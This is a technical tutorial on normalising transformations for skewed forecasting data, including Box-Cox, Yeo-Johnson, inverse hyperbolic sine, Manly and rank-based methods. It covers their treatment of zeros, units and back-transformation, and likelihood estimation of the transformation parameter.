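# Normalising transformations for skewed data in forecasting: choosing one and checking its effect

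## What does a transformation do to a skewed series, and why use one?

A normalising transformation is an increasing, invertible function that forecasters apply to a series before fitting a model, to bring the model's errors closer to the symmetric, bell-shaped normal distribution. The logarithm is the best-known example. Forecasters use these transformations mainly on quantities that cannot fall below zero but can rise far above their usual level, such as sales, electricity demand or asset price volatility.

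Quantities of this kind tend to be skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones. Skewness measures this asymmetry. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for any symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail is on the right. Taking logarithms shortens a right tail because it turns equal ratios into equal distances. For example, the gaps between 10, 100 and 1,000 are 90 and 900, but their logarithms are evenly spaced.

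A transformation can also be too strong. The University of York's *Introduction to Statistics for Research* gives an example using data on lymphatic flow in the arms of arthritis patients. A square root made the data less skewed and their spread more uniform, but a logarithm produced a long tail on the left.

In forecasting, the transformation is the first of four steps:

1. Transform: replace each observation y by w = g(y), for instance w = ln y.
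2. Fit a model to the transformed series w.
3. Forecast w over the horizon h, the number of periods ahead.
4. Back-transform: apply the inverse function (for ln, the exponential) to carry the forecast to the original scale.

The model in step 2 is often an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model. It first differences the series, replacing each value by its change from an earlier one to remove trend or seasonality, and then predicts the differenced series from its own recent values and recent errors. A residual is the gap between an observation and the value that the fitted model gives for it from earlier data. Step 3 produces a forecast distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the possible future values given the past.

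### Where the practice came from

Statisticians were transforming data long before forecasters were. *The theory and application of transformation in statistics* (1962), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, traces the subject to a 1922 genetics paper by R. A. Fisher. Fisher replaced a proportion p with 2 arcsin √p, whose variance hardly depends on the true proportion. About fourteen years later, Bartlett introduced the square-root transformation for a similar purpose.

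Each of these was a single function for a single kind of data. Tukey (1957), in *On the Comparative Anatomy of Transformations*, considered whole families of functions, in particular (y + c) raised to a power p, with the logarithm as a limiting case. Powers of 1 or less had proved useful far more often than others. Box and Cox (1964), in *An Analysis of Transformations*, treated the power as an unknown parameter, λ, and estimated it from the data along with the rest of the model. On their scale, λ = 1 leaves the shape of the data unchanged, λ = 0 gives the logarithm, and λ = −1 gives the reciprocal with its sign reversed to keep the values in the same order.

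Their examples came from designed experiments, and they mentioned time series only as a possible extension. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins brought the idea into forecasting in their 1970 book *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*, which also established ARIMA modelling. In one of its best-known examples, they model the logarithm of monthly airline passenger numbers, whose summer peaks grow as traffic grows.

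### Three aims that may conflict

Box and Cox wanted one transformation to produce a simple structure for the expected values, constant error variance and normal errors. For a forecaster, this means an additive structure, in which trend and seasonality no longer multiply; a stable variance, so that fluctuations are the same size at high and low levels; and errors that are close to normal.

Additive structure is the easiest to show with a numerical example. The level of the quarterly series below doubles every year, from 100 to 200 to 400. The first quarter is always 0.8 times the year's level, and the third is always 1.25 times.

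| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 100 | 125 | 100 | 45 |
| Year 2 | 160 | 200 | 250 | 200 | 90 |
| Year 3 | 320 | 400 | 500 | 400 | 180 |
| Year 1, natural log | 4.382 | 4.605 | 4.828 | 4.605 | 0.446 |
| Year 2, natural log | 5.075 | 5.298 | 5.521 | 5.298 | 0.446 |
| Year 3, natural log | 5.768 | 5.991 | 6.215 | 5.991 | 0.446 |

(The last column uses unrounded logarithms.)

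On the original scale, the seasonal swing doubles each year. A model that adds a fixed third-quarter effect to the level averages the observed effects of +25, +50 and +100 to get about +58, but in year 4, when the level is 800, the true effect is +200. On the log scale, the third quarter is 0.223 above the level every year, and each quarter exceeds the same quarter of the previous year by the logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Seasonal differencing therefore produces a constant on the log scale, but growing changes on the original scale.

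If a series y is the product of a trend T, a seasonal factor S and a remainder R, then ln y = ln T + ln S + ln R. In *6.1 Time series components*, a section of their online OTexts textbook, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos recommend an additive decomposition when the seasonal swings do not vary with the level of the series, and a multiplicative one when they appear proportional to it. Many series fall somewhere between. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe values of λ between 0 and 1 as a continuum from multiplicative to additive models.

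How well a transformation g stabilises the variance depends on its slope. Around a level m, a small deviation d becomes roughly g′(m) × d after transformation. If the standard deviation of the errors is proportional to the level, the logarithm makes it roughly constant, because the slope of ln y at m is 1/m. For example, an error of 10% is 10 units at a level of 100 and 40 units at 400, but about 0.1 on the log scale in both cases. If the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the level, as it does for many counts, the square root makes it roughly constant, whereas the logarithm would leave the errors larger at low levels than at high ones.

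How much each aim contributes to the choice of λ varies with the data. Box and Cox separated the contributions using an experiment on the survival times of 48 animals, each given one of three poisons and one of four treatments. Normality within the groups barely narrowed the choice, since values of λ as far apart as −1 and 2 were acceptable on that ground alone. Constant variance had the major effect, and additivity contributed some further information. Each group had only four animals, too few to show much about the shape of the errors, so normality may not always be the weakest guide. Still, a λ estimated to make data normal may be useful mainly because it achieves one of the other aims. The reciprocal (λ = −1) was compatible with all three aims and cut the variance within groups to about a third, measured on a comparable scale.

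In other data, evening out the spread can distort the trend. Atkinson, Riani and Corbellini (2021), in *The Box-Cox Transformation*, examined the jaw length of foetuses, which rises in a straight line with gestational age while its spread also rises. Taking logarithms evens out the spread but bends the line. The estimated λ of 0.75 was a compromise between an even spread and a straight line. A quadratic curve on the log scale fitted most of the observations well, but after back-transformation it curved increasingly at ages above 28 weeks, near the edge of the data. Such curvature is a risk for forecasters, who always work beyond the edge of the data. Atkinson and colleagues preferred to apply the same transformation to both the observations and the straight line, which kept the line straight on the original scale and still stabilised the variance.

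The same conflict can arise in a time series. Suppose the seasonal swings grow in proportion to the level, as in the table, but the noise comes from a measuring instrument with a constant error of about 5 units. Taking logarithms makes the seasonality additive, but the noise is no longer constant. Its size on the log scale falls from 0.05 at a level of 100 to 0.0125 at 400.

When the aims of a transformation conflict, Box and Cox would often put simplicity of structure first, because an approximate answer about a meaningful quantity is more useful than an exact answer about an artificial one. A forecaster's priorities depend on whether the work calls for point forecasts or prediction intervals. A wrong structure directly harms the point forecast, and the harm grows with the horizon. Uneven variance and skewed errors do much of their harm to the prediction intervals.

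### The errors matter, and the histogram can mislead

The normality assumption in a forecasting model concerns the errors that remain once the model has used the past, so a skewed histogram of the whole series is not enough reason to take logarithms. That histogram mixes the errors with the trend, the seasonality and everything else the model is meant to explain. The University of Melbourne's *Worried about Normality?* makes the same point about regression, where the overall distribution of the data is not informative unless the data are a single random sample.

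A 120-month series might follow the curve 100 + t²/12, where t counts the months, plus normal errors with a standard deviation of 20. The level climbs from 100 to 1,300 but stays below 400 for half of that time, so the histogram has a long right tail. The errors are nevertheless normal with constant variance, so the data don't need a transformation. Taking logarithms would do harm by making the variance uneven, with the standard deviation of the errors falling from about 0.2 at the start to 0.015 at the end. If the trend were a straight line, the histogram would be nearly flat, which is also far from normal, even though the errors would still be normal with constant variance.

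A series' histogram can also hide strong skewness in the one-step forecast errors. In a series where each value equals 0.9 times the previous one plus a fresh shock, every observation is a weighted sum of many past shocks, and summing pushes a distribution towards the normal. If the shocks, and therefore the one-step forecast errors, have a skewness of 2, the series has a skewness of only about 0.6.

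So we should check the residuals of a fitted model for normality, though even there it is a convenience. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos write in OTexts' *7.3 Evaluating the regression model* that normal residuals are not essential for forecasting but make prediction intervals much easier to calculate. The Melbourne consultants rank normality as the least important assumption, provided the sample is large. This is true for estimated coefficients, which average over many errors, but not for a prediction interval for a single future value. That value has its own error, and a longer history does not make the distribution of that error more normal.

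Residuals can also be non-normal because their tails are too fat, even if they are symmetric. A power or logarithm is a poor remedy for that because it stretches one side of the distribution and compresses the other. MathWorks' guide *Residual Diagnostics* suggests a Student's t error distribution for such cases.

### Mean, median and the way back

A skewed forecast distribution has no single obvious centre, so the best point forecast depends on how the user measures error. The mean is best under squared error, because the expected squared error of a forecast x is the variance plus the squared distance between x and the mean, and only that distance depends on x. The median is best under absolute error. Raising x slightly increases the error when the outcome is below x and reduces it when the outcome is above, and the two effects balance when each case has probability one half.

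The mean and median coincide in a symmetric distribution, but in a skewed one they differ, and the difference can reverse a ranking of forecasters. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile, right-skewed asset and compared three forecasters. One knew the process and reported the true mean each day, an optimist always reported 5, and a pessimist always reported 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist, who ignored the data, had a slightly lower absolute error than the informed forecaster, 0.96 against 0.97. When the informed forecaster reported the median instead, which in this simulation is 0.455 times the mean, the absolute error fell to 0.86.

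The problem was that the score did not match the forecast. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) treats absolute error as an incoherent test of a forecaster who has reported means, since a forecaster who had known the score would have reported the median. Sometimes the forecast's use determines which of the two to report. Box and Cox pointed out that for quantities that add up physically, such as the yield of a production batch, the mean on the original scale determines the long-run total, whatever the shape of the distribution.

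An increasing transformation, such as the logarithm, preserves order. If a future value has a 90% chance of lying below some number, its logarithm has a 90% chance of lying below the logarithm of that number. Transforming a quantile, such as the median, and then reversing the transformation therefore gives the same quantile on the original scale. This usually isn't true of the mean. For example, the logarithms of 50 and 200 average to the logarithm of 100, but 50 and 200 average to 125.

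A forecast of next month's sales might be normal on the natural-log scale, centred at ln 100 (4.605) with a standard deviation of 0.5. Back-transformation puts the median at 100 and the points one standard deviation below and above the centre at 61 and 165. The distribution is now skewed to the right, with a skewness of about 1.75, and its long upper tail pulls the mean up to about 113. Reporting the mean minimises expected squared error, while reporting the median minimises expected absolute error, so the best single forecast from the same model and data depends on which error the planner wants to minimise.

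## Which transformations are available, and how do they treat zeros and negative values?

The logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, but many series contain zeros, such as the daily sales of a slow-moving product, or negative values, such as net migration. The main families of transformation differ in how they handle these values and how strongly they compress large ones. As before, y is the original value and w is the transformed one.

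### Box-Cox

For a positive value y, the Box-Cox transformation is

w = (y^λ − 1)/λ if λ ≠ 0, and w = ln y if λ = 0.

The inverse is y = (1 + λw)^(1/λ), or y = e^w when λ = 0.

The logarithm belongs to the family because it is the limit of w = (y^λ − 1)/λ as λ approaches 0. Expanding y^λ = e^(λ ln y) as 1 + λ ln y + (λ ln y)²/2 + … gives w = ln y + λ(ln y)²/2 + …, and every term after the first vanishes in the limit. For y = 100, w is 5.849 at λ = 0.1, 4.713 at λ = 0.01 and 4.616 at λ = 0.001, while ln 100 is 4.605. A plain power y^λ would lead to the same analysis, because subtracting 1 and dividing by λ changes only the origin and units. Box and Cox preferred the longer form because it is continuous at λ = 0.

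The slope of the transformation at y is y^(λ−1). When λ is below 1, the slope falls as y rises, which pulls in the right tail:

| y | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Last gap ÷ previous gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0 | 9 | 99 | 999 | 10 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0 | 4.32 | 18 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| λ = 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 | 1 |
| λ = −1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.1 |

The ratio in the last column is 10^λ. With λ above 1, the slope rises with y instead, which suits data with a long left tail.

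A moderate λ has little effect on data that lie far from zero relative to their spread. If a series stays between 9,970 and 10,030, the slope of the logarithm changes by only 0.6% over that range, so taking logs leaves any skewness almost unchanged. Only an extreme λ would noticeably change the shape of such data. *Power Transform Revisited* (Xu and Cormode, 2026) gives the example of four values, 10, 10, 10 and 9.9, for which the best-fitting λ is about 358. The transformed values then reach about 10^355, which is more than standard double-precision numbers can hold. Xu and Cormode's remedies include limiting λ so that the results stay within range, and the Python library SciPy has adopted their code. An R package, *Location and Scale Invariant Power Transformations* (2025), instead provides versions of Box-Cox and Yeo-Johnson that do not depend on how far the data lie from zero.

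Box-Cox works with zeros if λ is positive, since 0^λ is 0 and the transformed value is −1/λ. For example, the square root (λ = 0.5) maps zero to −2. If λ is zero or negative, a zero has no finite transformed value. Negative values need a shift or a different family of transformations.

### Yeo-Johnson and its relatives

In 2000, In-Kwon Yeo and Richard Johnson extended Box-Cox to the whole number line. Their transformation has four branches:

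| | Formula | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0, λ ≠ 0 | w = ((y + 1)^λ − 1)/λ | y = (1 + λw)^(1/λ) − 1 |
| y ≥ 0, λ = 0 | w = ln(y + 1) | y = e^w − 1 |
| y < 0, λ ≠ 2 | w = −((1 − y)^(2−λ) − 1)/(2 − λ) | y = 1 − (1 − (2 − λ)w)^(1/(2−λ)) |
| y < 0, λ = 2 | w = −ln(1 − y) | y = 1 − e^(−w) |

For y ≥ 0, the Yeo-Johnson transformation is Box-Cox applied to y + 1 (*SecureFedYJ*, 2022). For negative y, it is Box-Cox applied to 1 − y, with 2 − λ in place of λ and the sign of the result reversed. Zero always maps to zero.

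The switch to 2 − λ makes the two halves join smoothly. The slope is (1 + y)^(λ−1) to the right of zero and (1 − y)^(1−λ) to the left, so both are 1 at zero. With λ below 1, the slope falls steadily from left to right across the whole line, which compresses the right tail and stretches the left one. That is useful for right-skewed data but can produce very large negative values:

| y | −9 | −1 | 0 | 9 | 99 |
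|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo-Johnson, λ = 0.5 | −20.42 | −1.22 | 0 | 4.32 | 18 |
| Yeo-Johnson, λ = 0 | −49.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Symmetrised, λ = 0 | −2.30 | −0.69 | 0 | 2.30 | 4.61 |

At λ = 0, Yeo-Johnson takes the logarithm of positive values but roughly squares negative ones. A series with occasional deep negative spikes would therefore look worse after the transformation.

The symmetrised version in the last row treats positive and negative values alike. It computes ((|y| + 1)^λ − 1)/λ and gives the result the sign of y. The inverse computes (1 + λ|w|)^(1/λ) − 1 and gives the result the sign of w, the transformed value. Atkinson and colleagues call this function by its older name, the modulus transformation, which John and Draper introduced in 1980 for data with long tails on both sides. Gaskin and Abel (2025), in *Deep learning four decades of human migration*, applied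 it with λ = 0.7 to the data that their neural network learned to match, including net migration. The transformation shortens symmetric fat tails, which ordinary powers and logarithms do not, but it cannot correct a skewed distribution centred on zero as Yeo-Johnson can.

Another option is to use different λs for positive and negative values. Atkinson and colleagues developed tests for whether the two differ, and found that John and Draper's data needed two λs.

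### Added constants and units of measurement

The simplest way to take the logarithm of a series with zeros is to add a constant c first, giving w = ln(y + c), with inverse y = e^w − c. Every y must exceed −c, and the transformed values can be any real number. The same shift works with any λ, and Box and Cox included it as a second parameter in their original paper.

The choice of c can greatly change the transformed values. *Accurate Prediction of Global Mean Temperature through Data Transformation Techniques* (2023) adds the absolute value of the series minimum plus a small positive number ε before applying Box-Cox. The series −3, −1, 0, 2, 5 then becomes approximately ε, 2, 3, 5, 8. The logarithms of the last four values lie between 0.69 and 2.08, but the logarithm of the first is −6.9 if ε is 0.001 and −13.8 if ε is 0.000001, so an arbitrary choice of ε makes the smallest observation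 an extreme outlier. If λ is 0.5 instead, both choices of ε put that observation close to −2. A later observation below −3 − ε cannot be transformed under most choices of λ, so a shift based on the past minimum can fail on new data.

Estimating c from the data is difficult too. Atkinson and colleagues note that the range of possible observations depends on c, which breaks a condition of standard likelihood theory. With the shifted logarithm, the likelihood grows without limit as c approaches the value that makes the smallest shifted observation zero.

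Choosing c is equivalent to choosing a unit of measurement, because ln(y + c) equals ln c + ln(1 + y/c). As *Measurement Invariance, Entropy, and Probability* (2010) explains, a function of the form log(1 + bx) is close to linear for small x and close to logarithmic for large x, and b determines where the change happens. With ln(1 + y), it happens around y = 1, whatever "1" stands for. The table shows what this means for sales of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 items:

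| Transformation and unit | Gap from 500 to 5,000 | Gap from 5,000 to 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ln y, any unit | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| ln(1 + y), single items | 2.301 | 2.302 |
| ln(1 + y), thousands | 1.386 | 2.140 |
| ln(1 + y), millions | 0.0045 | 0.0438 |

ln(1 + y) is almost a logarithm when y is measured in single items, but almost linear when y is measured in millions. In millions, the second gap between the transformed values is 9.8 times the first, compared with 10 times on the original scale.

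Box-Cox does not have this problem. Multiplying y by a constant k turns w into k^λ × w + (k^λ − 1)/λ, which is only a linear change. A model with a constant term absorbs it, so the estimated λ is the same in dollars and in cents. (The Jacobian term, explained in the next section, offsets the change in spread.)

In Yeo-Johnson, by contrast, the 1 inside the brackets stays fixed when the data are rescaled. The logarithm's slope at 50,000 items is one tenth of its slope at 5,000. To match that ratio, Yeo-Johnson needs a λ of about 0 if the data are in single items, but about −52 if they are in millions. A λ reported for Yeo-Johnson therefore means little without the unit. One remedy is to divide the series by a typical value, such as its training-period median, before transforming it, which gives the same result in any unit.

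The dependence on units becomes severe when the share of zeros varies. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, studied the practice in economics of estimating a policy's effect on ln(1 + y) or a similar function and reporting it as a percentage. They proved that if the policy changes the share of zeros, the estimated effect can take any size, depending on the unit of y. They also re-ran published analyses that used one such function, the inverse hyperbolic sine. In half of the papers, multiplying the outcome by 100, as in switching from dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than 100%.

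The change is roughly the effect on the share of non-zero values times the logarithm of the multiplier. The same arithmetic applies to a seasonal effect in a forecasting model. If a shop sells nothing on 50% of June days but on only 20% of December days, switching from dollars to cents adds about 0.3 × ln 100, or 1.4, to the December effect on the transformed scale. The choice of unit affects forecasters less than economists, because back-transformation returns the forecast to the original unit. But changing the unit still changes the shape of the series the model fits, so the forecasts will generally differ.

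### The inverse hyperbolic sine and Johnson's S_U

The inverse hyperbolic sine, written arsinh, accepts zeros and negative values without an added constant:

w = arsinh(y) = ln(y + √(y² + 1)), with inverse y = sinh(w) = (e^w − e^(−w))/2.

The inverse hyperbolic sine, w = asinh(y), maps 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 to 0, 0.88, 3.00, 5.30 and 7.60, and −10 to −3.00. It is close to y near zero and to ln(2y) for large positive y. It compresses both tails equally, and its output can be any real number, so every forecast of w can be converted back to y.

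The plain version has the same problem with units as ln(1 + y). Forecasters can solve it with a location ξ and a positive scale s:

w = arsinh((y − ξ)/s), with inverse y = ξ + s × sinh(w).

The transformation is nearly linear for values within about s of ξ and approximately logarithmic for those much farther away. If ξ and s are estimated from the data, for instance as the median and a measure of spread, changing the units leaves w unchanged. Electricity-price forecasters use the function this way because their series contain both negative prices and extreme spikes. Econometricians use a variant, arsinh(θy)/θ, in which θ adjusts the strength of the transformation and the result approaches y as θ approaches 0. *Improved Density and Distribution Function Estimation* (2017) traces it to a 1949 paper by the statistician Norman Johnson.

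Johnson's S_U system (U for "unbounded") adds two more parameters:

z = γ + δ × arsinh((y − ξ)/s), with inverse y = ξ + s × sinh((z − γ)/δ).

Here z is a standard normal variable, δ is positive and sets how heavy the tails are (smaller means heavier), and γ sets the skewness. With ξ = 0, s = 1, δ = 1 and γ = 0, the central 95% of the distribution runs from −3.48 to 3.48. Changing γ to −1 skews the distribution strongly to the right, so that the central 95% runs from −1.11 to 9.62, with a median of 1.18.

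A normal forecast on the arsinh scale implies an S_U forecast distribution on the original scale. If the transformed value w is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then y follows an S_U distribution with δ = 1/σ and γ = −μ/σ.

Neither version makes every heavy-tailed distribution normal. For example, applying arsinh to a standard Cauchy variable, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, gives a symmetric distribution whose tails shrink exponentially. These tails are much thinner than the Cauchy's but still fatter than a normal distribution's.

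### Manly's exponential transformation

B. F. J. Manly proposed another transformation for data of either sign in 1976:

w = (e^(λy) − 1)/λ if λ ≠ 0, and w = y if λ = 0.

The inverse is y = ln(1 + λw)/λ. The transformation is Box-Cox applied to e^y, so λ = 0 leaves the data unchanged. Sochaniwsky and McNicholas (2025), in *Parsimonious Ultrametric Manly Mixture Models*, chose it over Yeo-Johnson for its mathematical convenience and noted that it can handle both left- and right-skewed data.

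Right-skewed data need a negative λ, which compresses large values severely. At λ = −0.01, y values of −50, 0, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 become w values of −64.9, 0, 39.3, 63.2, 99.3 and 99.995, and w can never reach 100. The transformation suits mildly skewed data better than heavy-tailed data, because a small error in forecasting w near 100 becomes a huge error in y. For example, a w of 99 corresponds to a y of 461, and a w of 99.9 to a y of 691.

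Manly's λ responds differently from Box-Cox's when the measurement scale changes. Adding a constant to every observation, as in converting Celsius to kelvin, changes w only linearly and does not affect the estimated λ. Changing the unit rescales λ, for example from −0.01 per item to −10 per thousand items, but the fitted model is the same.

### Rank-based normalisation

Rank-based methods have no formula with a λ. They sort the n training values and replace each by the normal quantile that matches its rank:

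w = Φ⁻¹((rank − ½)/n),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution. With five training values, 3, 8, 10, 40 and 900, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the transformed values are −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52 and 1.28. The result would be the same if the largest value were 90 or 9 million. Zeros, negative values, outliers and changes of unit therefore cause no difficulty.

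On its own, this maps only the training values. Peterson and Cavanaugh (2020), in *Ordered quantile normalization*, extended it to a one-to-one function that also works on new data. Between two training values, the function interpolates along a straight line, so a new value of 25, halfway between 10 and 40, becomes 0.26. The inverse uses the same lines in reverse. Outside the training range, the function uses an approximation from a logistic curve fitted to the ranks and shifted to join the rest of the function, according to the guide to their R package on RDocumentation. There are no data there to check the shape of the function. The package's function issues a warning whenever it transforms values beyond the observed range, according to R Documentation's *orderNorm* page.

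Forecasters are likely to see that warning often, because new observations in a growing series regularly exceed the old maximum. With 120 monthly observations, the largest transformed value is about 2.64. Both the new data and the upper part of the forecast distribution then depend on the extrapolated curve. Differencing or detrending the series first reduces the problem.

A second drawback is that the method normalises the histogram of the series rather than the model's errors, so it would distort the earlier quadratic-trend series, which needed no transformation.

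### A hard case: many zeros

Suppose that a product sells nothing on 60 days out of 100, and sells 5, 10, 20 and 40 items on ten days each. The table shows where each transformation puts the zeros and some of the other values, and how skewed the result is:

| Transformation | y = 0 | y = 5 | y = 40 | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 40 | 1.73 |
| Manly, λ = −0.05 | 0 | 4.42 | 17.29 | 1.11 |
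| Box-Cox, λ = 0.5 | −2 | 2.47 | 10.65 | 0.98 |
| Rank-based, ties at their average rank | −0.52 | 0.39 | 1.64 | 0.86 |
| ln(1 + y), or Yeo-Johnson with λ = 0 | 0 | 1.79 | 3.71 | 0.71 |
| arsinh(y) | 0 | 2.31 | 4.38 | 0.65 |
| ln(y + 0.001) | −6.91 | 1.61 | 3.69 | 0.44 |

In every row, 60% of the days share the lowest value. A function maps all zeros to the same value, and an increasing function keeps that value the lowest. The median therefore equals the minimum, whereas a normal distribution has half its probability below the median. Rank-based normalisation guarantees normality only when there are no ties, and here it leaves more skewness than a simple logarithm.

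The row with the lowest skewness is arguably the worst. Under ln(y + 0.001), the gap between 0 and 5 is 8.5, while the gap between 5 and 40 is only 2.1. According to *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022), very small added constants mainly emphasise whether the outcome is positive. The transformed series is close to an on/off signal, and a pure on/off signal with 40% of days "on" has a skewness of 0.41. Choosing c to minimise skewness would discard most of the information about how much the shop sells. A large constant such as c = 100 has little effect, because the function is almost a straight line over this range.

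A normal forecast distribution on the ln(1 + y) scale always puts some probability below w = 0, which back-transforms to sales between −1 and 0. Setting those values to zero removes the negative sales, but the forecast probability of zero sales may still be wrong.

When zeros are common, it is usually better to use one model for the probability of a sale and another for its size. The transformation then applies only to the positive values. Chen and Roth note that econometricians have long used such two-part models, but warn that their assumptions can be hard to justify. If zeros are rare, the choice between ln(1 + y), arsinh and a square root matters less, provided that typical values are well above 1 in the chosen unit.

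### Why Box-Cox values are almost never exactly normal

A normal distribution extends without limit in both directions, but Box-Cox values do so only when λ = 0. For positive λ, w cannot fall below −1/λ, because y^λ cannot be negative. For negative λ, w always stays below −1/λ, so the ceiling is 1 when λ = −1, as the earlier table suggests. *Transforming variables to central normality* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2020) shows that Yeo-Johnson values have no limit when λ lies between 0 and 2. They have a ceiling of 1/|λ| when λ is below 0 and a floor of −1/(λ − 2) when λ is above 2.

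A ceiling on the transformed values can make a forecast impossible to convert back. Suppose a series doubles from 10 to 20 to 40. With λ = −1, the transformed values are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.975. A model that repeats the last change forecasts 1, which corresponds to an infinite y. A model that repeats the average change forecasts 1.0125, which corresponds to no valid y. The same ceiling can make the upper end of a prediction interval infinite.

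A ceiling on the transformed values also hides outliers. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw point out that with λ = −1, even a very large observation is transformed to just below 1, close to the bulk of the data. They propose replacing the curve beyond a chosen point C with its tangent line. With λ = −1 and C = 4, a value of 1,000 then becomes 63 instead of 0.999. For right-skewed variables, they set C at the upper quartile of the data. They use the modified function only for a first, outlier-resistant estimate of λ.

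Another solution is the dual transformation, w = (y^λ − y^(−λ))/(2λ), which Zhenlin Yang proposed in 2006. At λ = 0 it is the logarithm. Its inverse is y = (λw + √(λ²w² + 1))^(1/λ). The transformed values have no upper or lower limit. At λ = 0.5, for example, 0.01, 1 and 100 become −9.9, 0 and 9.9. However, the transformation requires strictly positive data, and *Bayesian transformation family selection* (2013) notes that no value of λ leaves the data unchanged.

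Forecasters who keep Box-Cox are implicitly using the power-normal distribution, which is the distribution of y when w is normal apart from the missing part beyond the limit. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the normal distribution before truncation, the density of y is

f(y) = y^(λ−1) / (A σ √(2π)) × exp(−(w − μ)² / (2σ²)).

The factor y^(λ−1) is the slope of the transformation. A is the share of the normal distribution on the permitted side of the limit, and dividing by it makes the total probability equal 1. For positive λ, A = Φ((μ + 1/λ)/σ), where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a given point. For negative λ, A = Φ(−(μ + 1/λ)/σ).

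The truncation often makes no practical difference. With λ = 0.5, μ = 18 (equivalent to y = 100) and σ = 4, the floor of −2 is five standard deviations below the mean, so A is almost exactly 1. The truncation matters for low values with a large spread. With μ = 2 (y = 4) and σ = 2, A is 0.977. The true median is then 4.11 and the 5th percentile is 0.29, whereas simple back-transformation gives 4 and 0.13.

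For negative λ, the density at large y is proportional to y^(λ−1). This right tail is heavy enough to make the mean infinite when −1 ≤ λ < 0. When A is close to 1, the tail carries very little probability, so the median and most quantiles remain usable.

Most methods nonetheless set A to 1. Maruo, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Flexibility under Box—Cox Normality*, report that estimating with the truncation term allows a wider range of shapes but can reduce precision and stop the calculation from converging. They therefore fitted the distribution with A = 1 and measured how well it could approximate other distributions. Their main measure was the overlap coefficient, the area that lies under both density curves, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap.

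They first tried 4,181 settings of a flexible four-parameter family that includes or approaches the gamma, Weibull and log-logistic distributions, and the overlap was at least 0.864 for every setting. They then fitted 165 laboratory variables from a US health survey, all strictly positive. The median overlap was 0.949. The fitted median was typically within 2% of the observed median, while the fitted interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the data) was typically off by about 8%.

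The fit was poor (overlap below 0.85) for 47 of the 165 variables. In 32 of these, many observations were clustered at the lowest values, and the fitted interquartile range was typically 45% too small. These 32 included every variable whose lower quartile equalled its median, so this was the same problem that a large number of zeros causes. Another six had observations clustered at repeated values. The remaining nine had several peaks, or a sharp peak with a broad tail, and their fitted spread was typically 35% too large, although the median was usually close.

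Maruo and colleagues fitted whole variables, not forecast errors, so these figures do not measure how well Box-Cox would work in a forecasting model. They suggest that for smooth, single-peaked positive data, the limit at −1/λ is a minor concern compared with pile-ups and multiple peaks, both of which a forecaster can see in a plot before fitting anything.

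## How is the strength of a transformation estimated?

After choosing a family such as Box-Cox, forecasters usually estimate λ from the data. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which estimates λ along with the forecasting model. Victor Guerrero's 1993 method needs no model and is based only on how the spread of the series changes with its level. A later method chooses the λ that gives the smallest one-step prediction error.

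### Maximum likelihood and the Jacobian term

An obvious approach is to transform the series with several values of λ, fit the model each time and keep the λ with the smallest residual variance. This doesn't work, because each λ puts the data in different units. Suppose the observations are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 items, and the model is just a constant mean:

| λ | Residual variance, y in items | Residual variance, y in thousands | Rescaled variance, y in items |
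|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,976 | 0.00298 | 2,976 |
| 0.5 | 45.8 | 0.0458 | 1,831 |
| 0 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 1,537 |
| −0.5 | 0.0286 | 28.6 | 1,831 |
| −1 | 0.00116 | 1,163 | 2,976 |

When the data are counted in single items, the variance keeps falling as λ falls, so the lowest λ on the list looks best. Counting in thousands of items instead makes the highest λ look best. The ranking depends on the unit and is unrelated to how well the model fits.

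Maximum likelihood avoids the problem by always working out the probability density of the original observations, whatever the λ. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Assume that each transformed value w is normal around the model's one-step forecast, with density f(w).
2. A small interval of width d around y becomes an interval of width y^(λ−1) × d after the transformation, because y^(λ−1) is the slope. Both intervals have the same probability, so the density of y is f(w) × y^(λ−1).
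3. Multiply these densities over all n observations and take logarithms. The slopes contribute (λ − 1) Σ ln y.
4. For a given λ, the best-fitting error variance is the average squared residual, σ̂²(λ). With that value, the normal densities contribute −(n/2) ln σ̂²(λ) plus a constant.

The log-likelihood to maximise is therefore

ℓ(λ) = −(n/2) ln σ̂²(λ) + (λ − 1) Σ ln y.

Statisticians call the product of the slopes the Jacobian, so the second part is called the Jacobian term. The multiplication in step 3 is valid for a time series because each density is conditional on the past and each w depends only on its own y. If differencing leaves the first few observations without residuals, the sum excludes them.

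The same argument works for any smooth transformation g, with Σ ln g′(y) as the Jacobian term. For Yeo-Johnson, the term is (λ − 1) Σ sign(y) ln(|y| + 1), where sign(y) is 1 for positive values and −1 for negative ones.

Box and Cox also gave a version that needs only residual variances. Let ẏ be the geometric mean of the observations, which is the exponential of their average logarithm. Then Σ ln y = n ln ẏ, and the log-likelihood becomes

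ℓ(λ) = −(n/2) ln[σ̂²(λ) / ẏ^(2(λ−1))].

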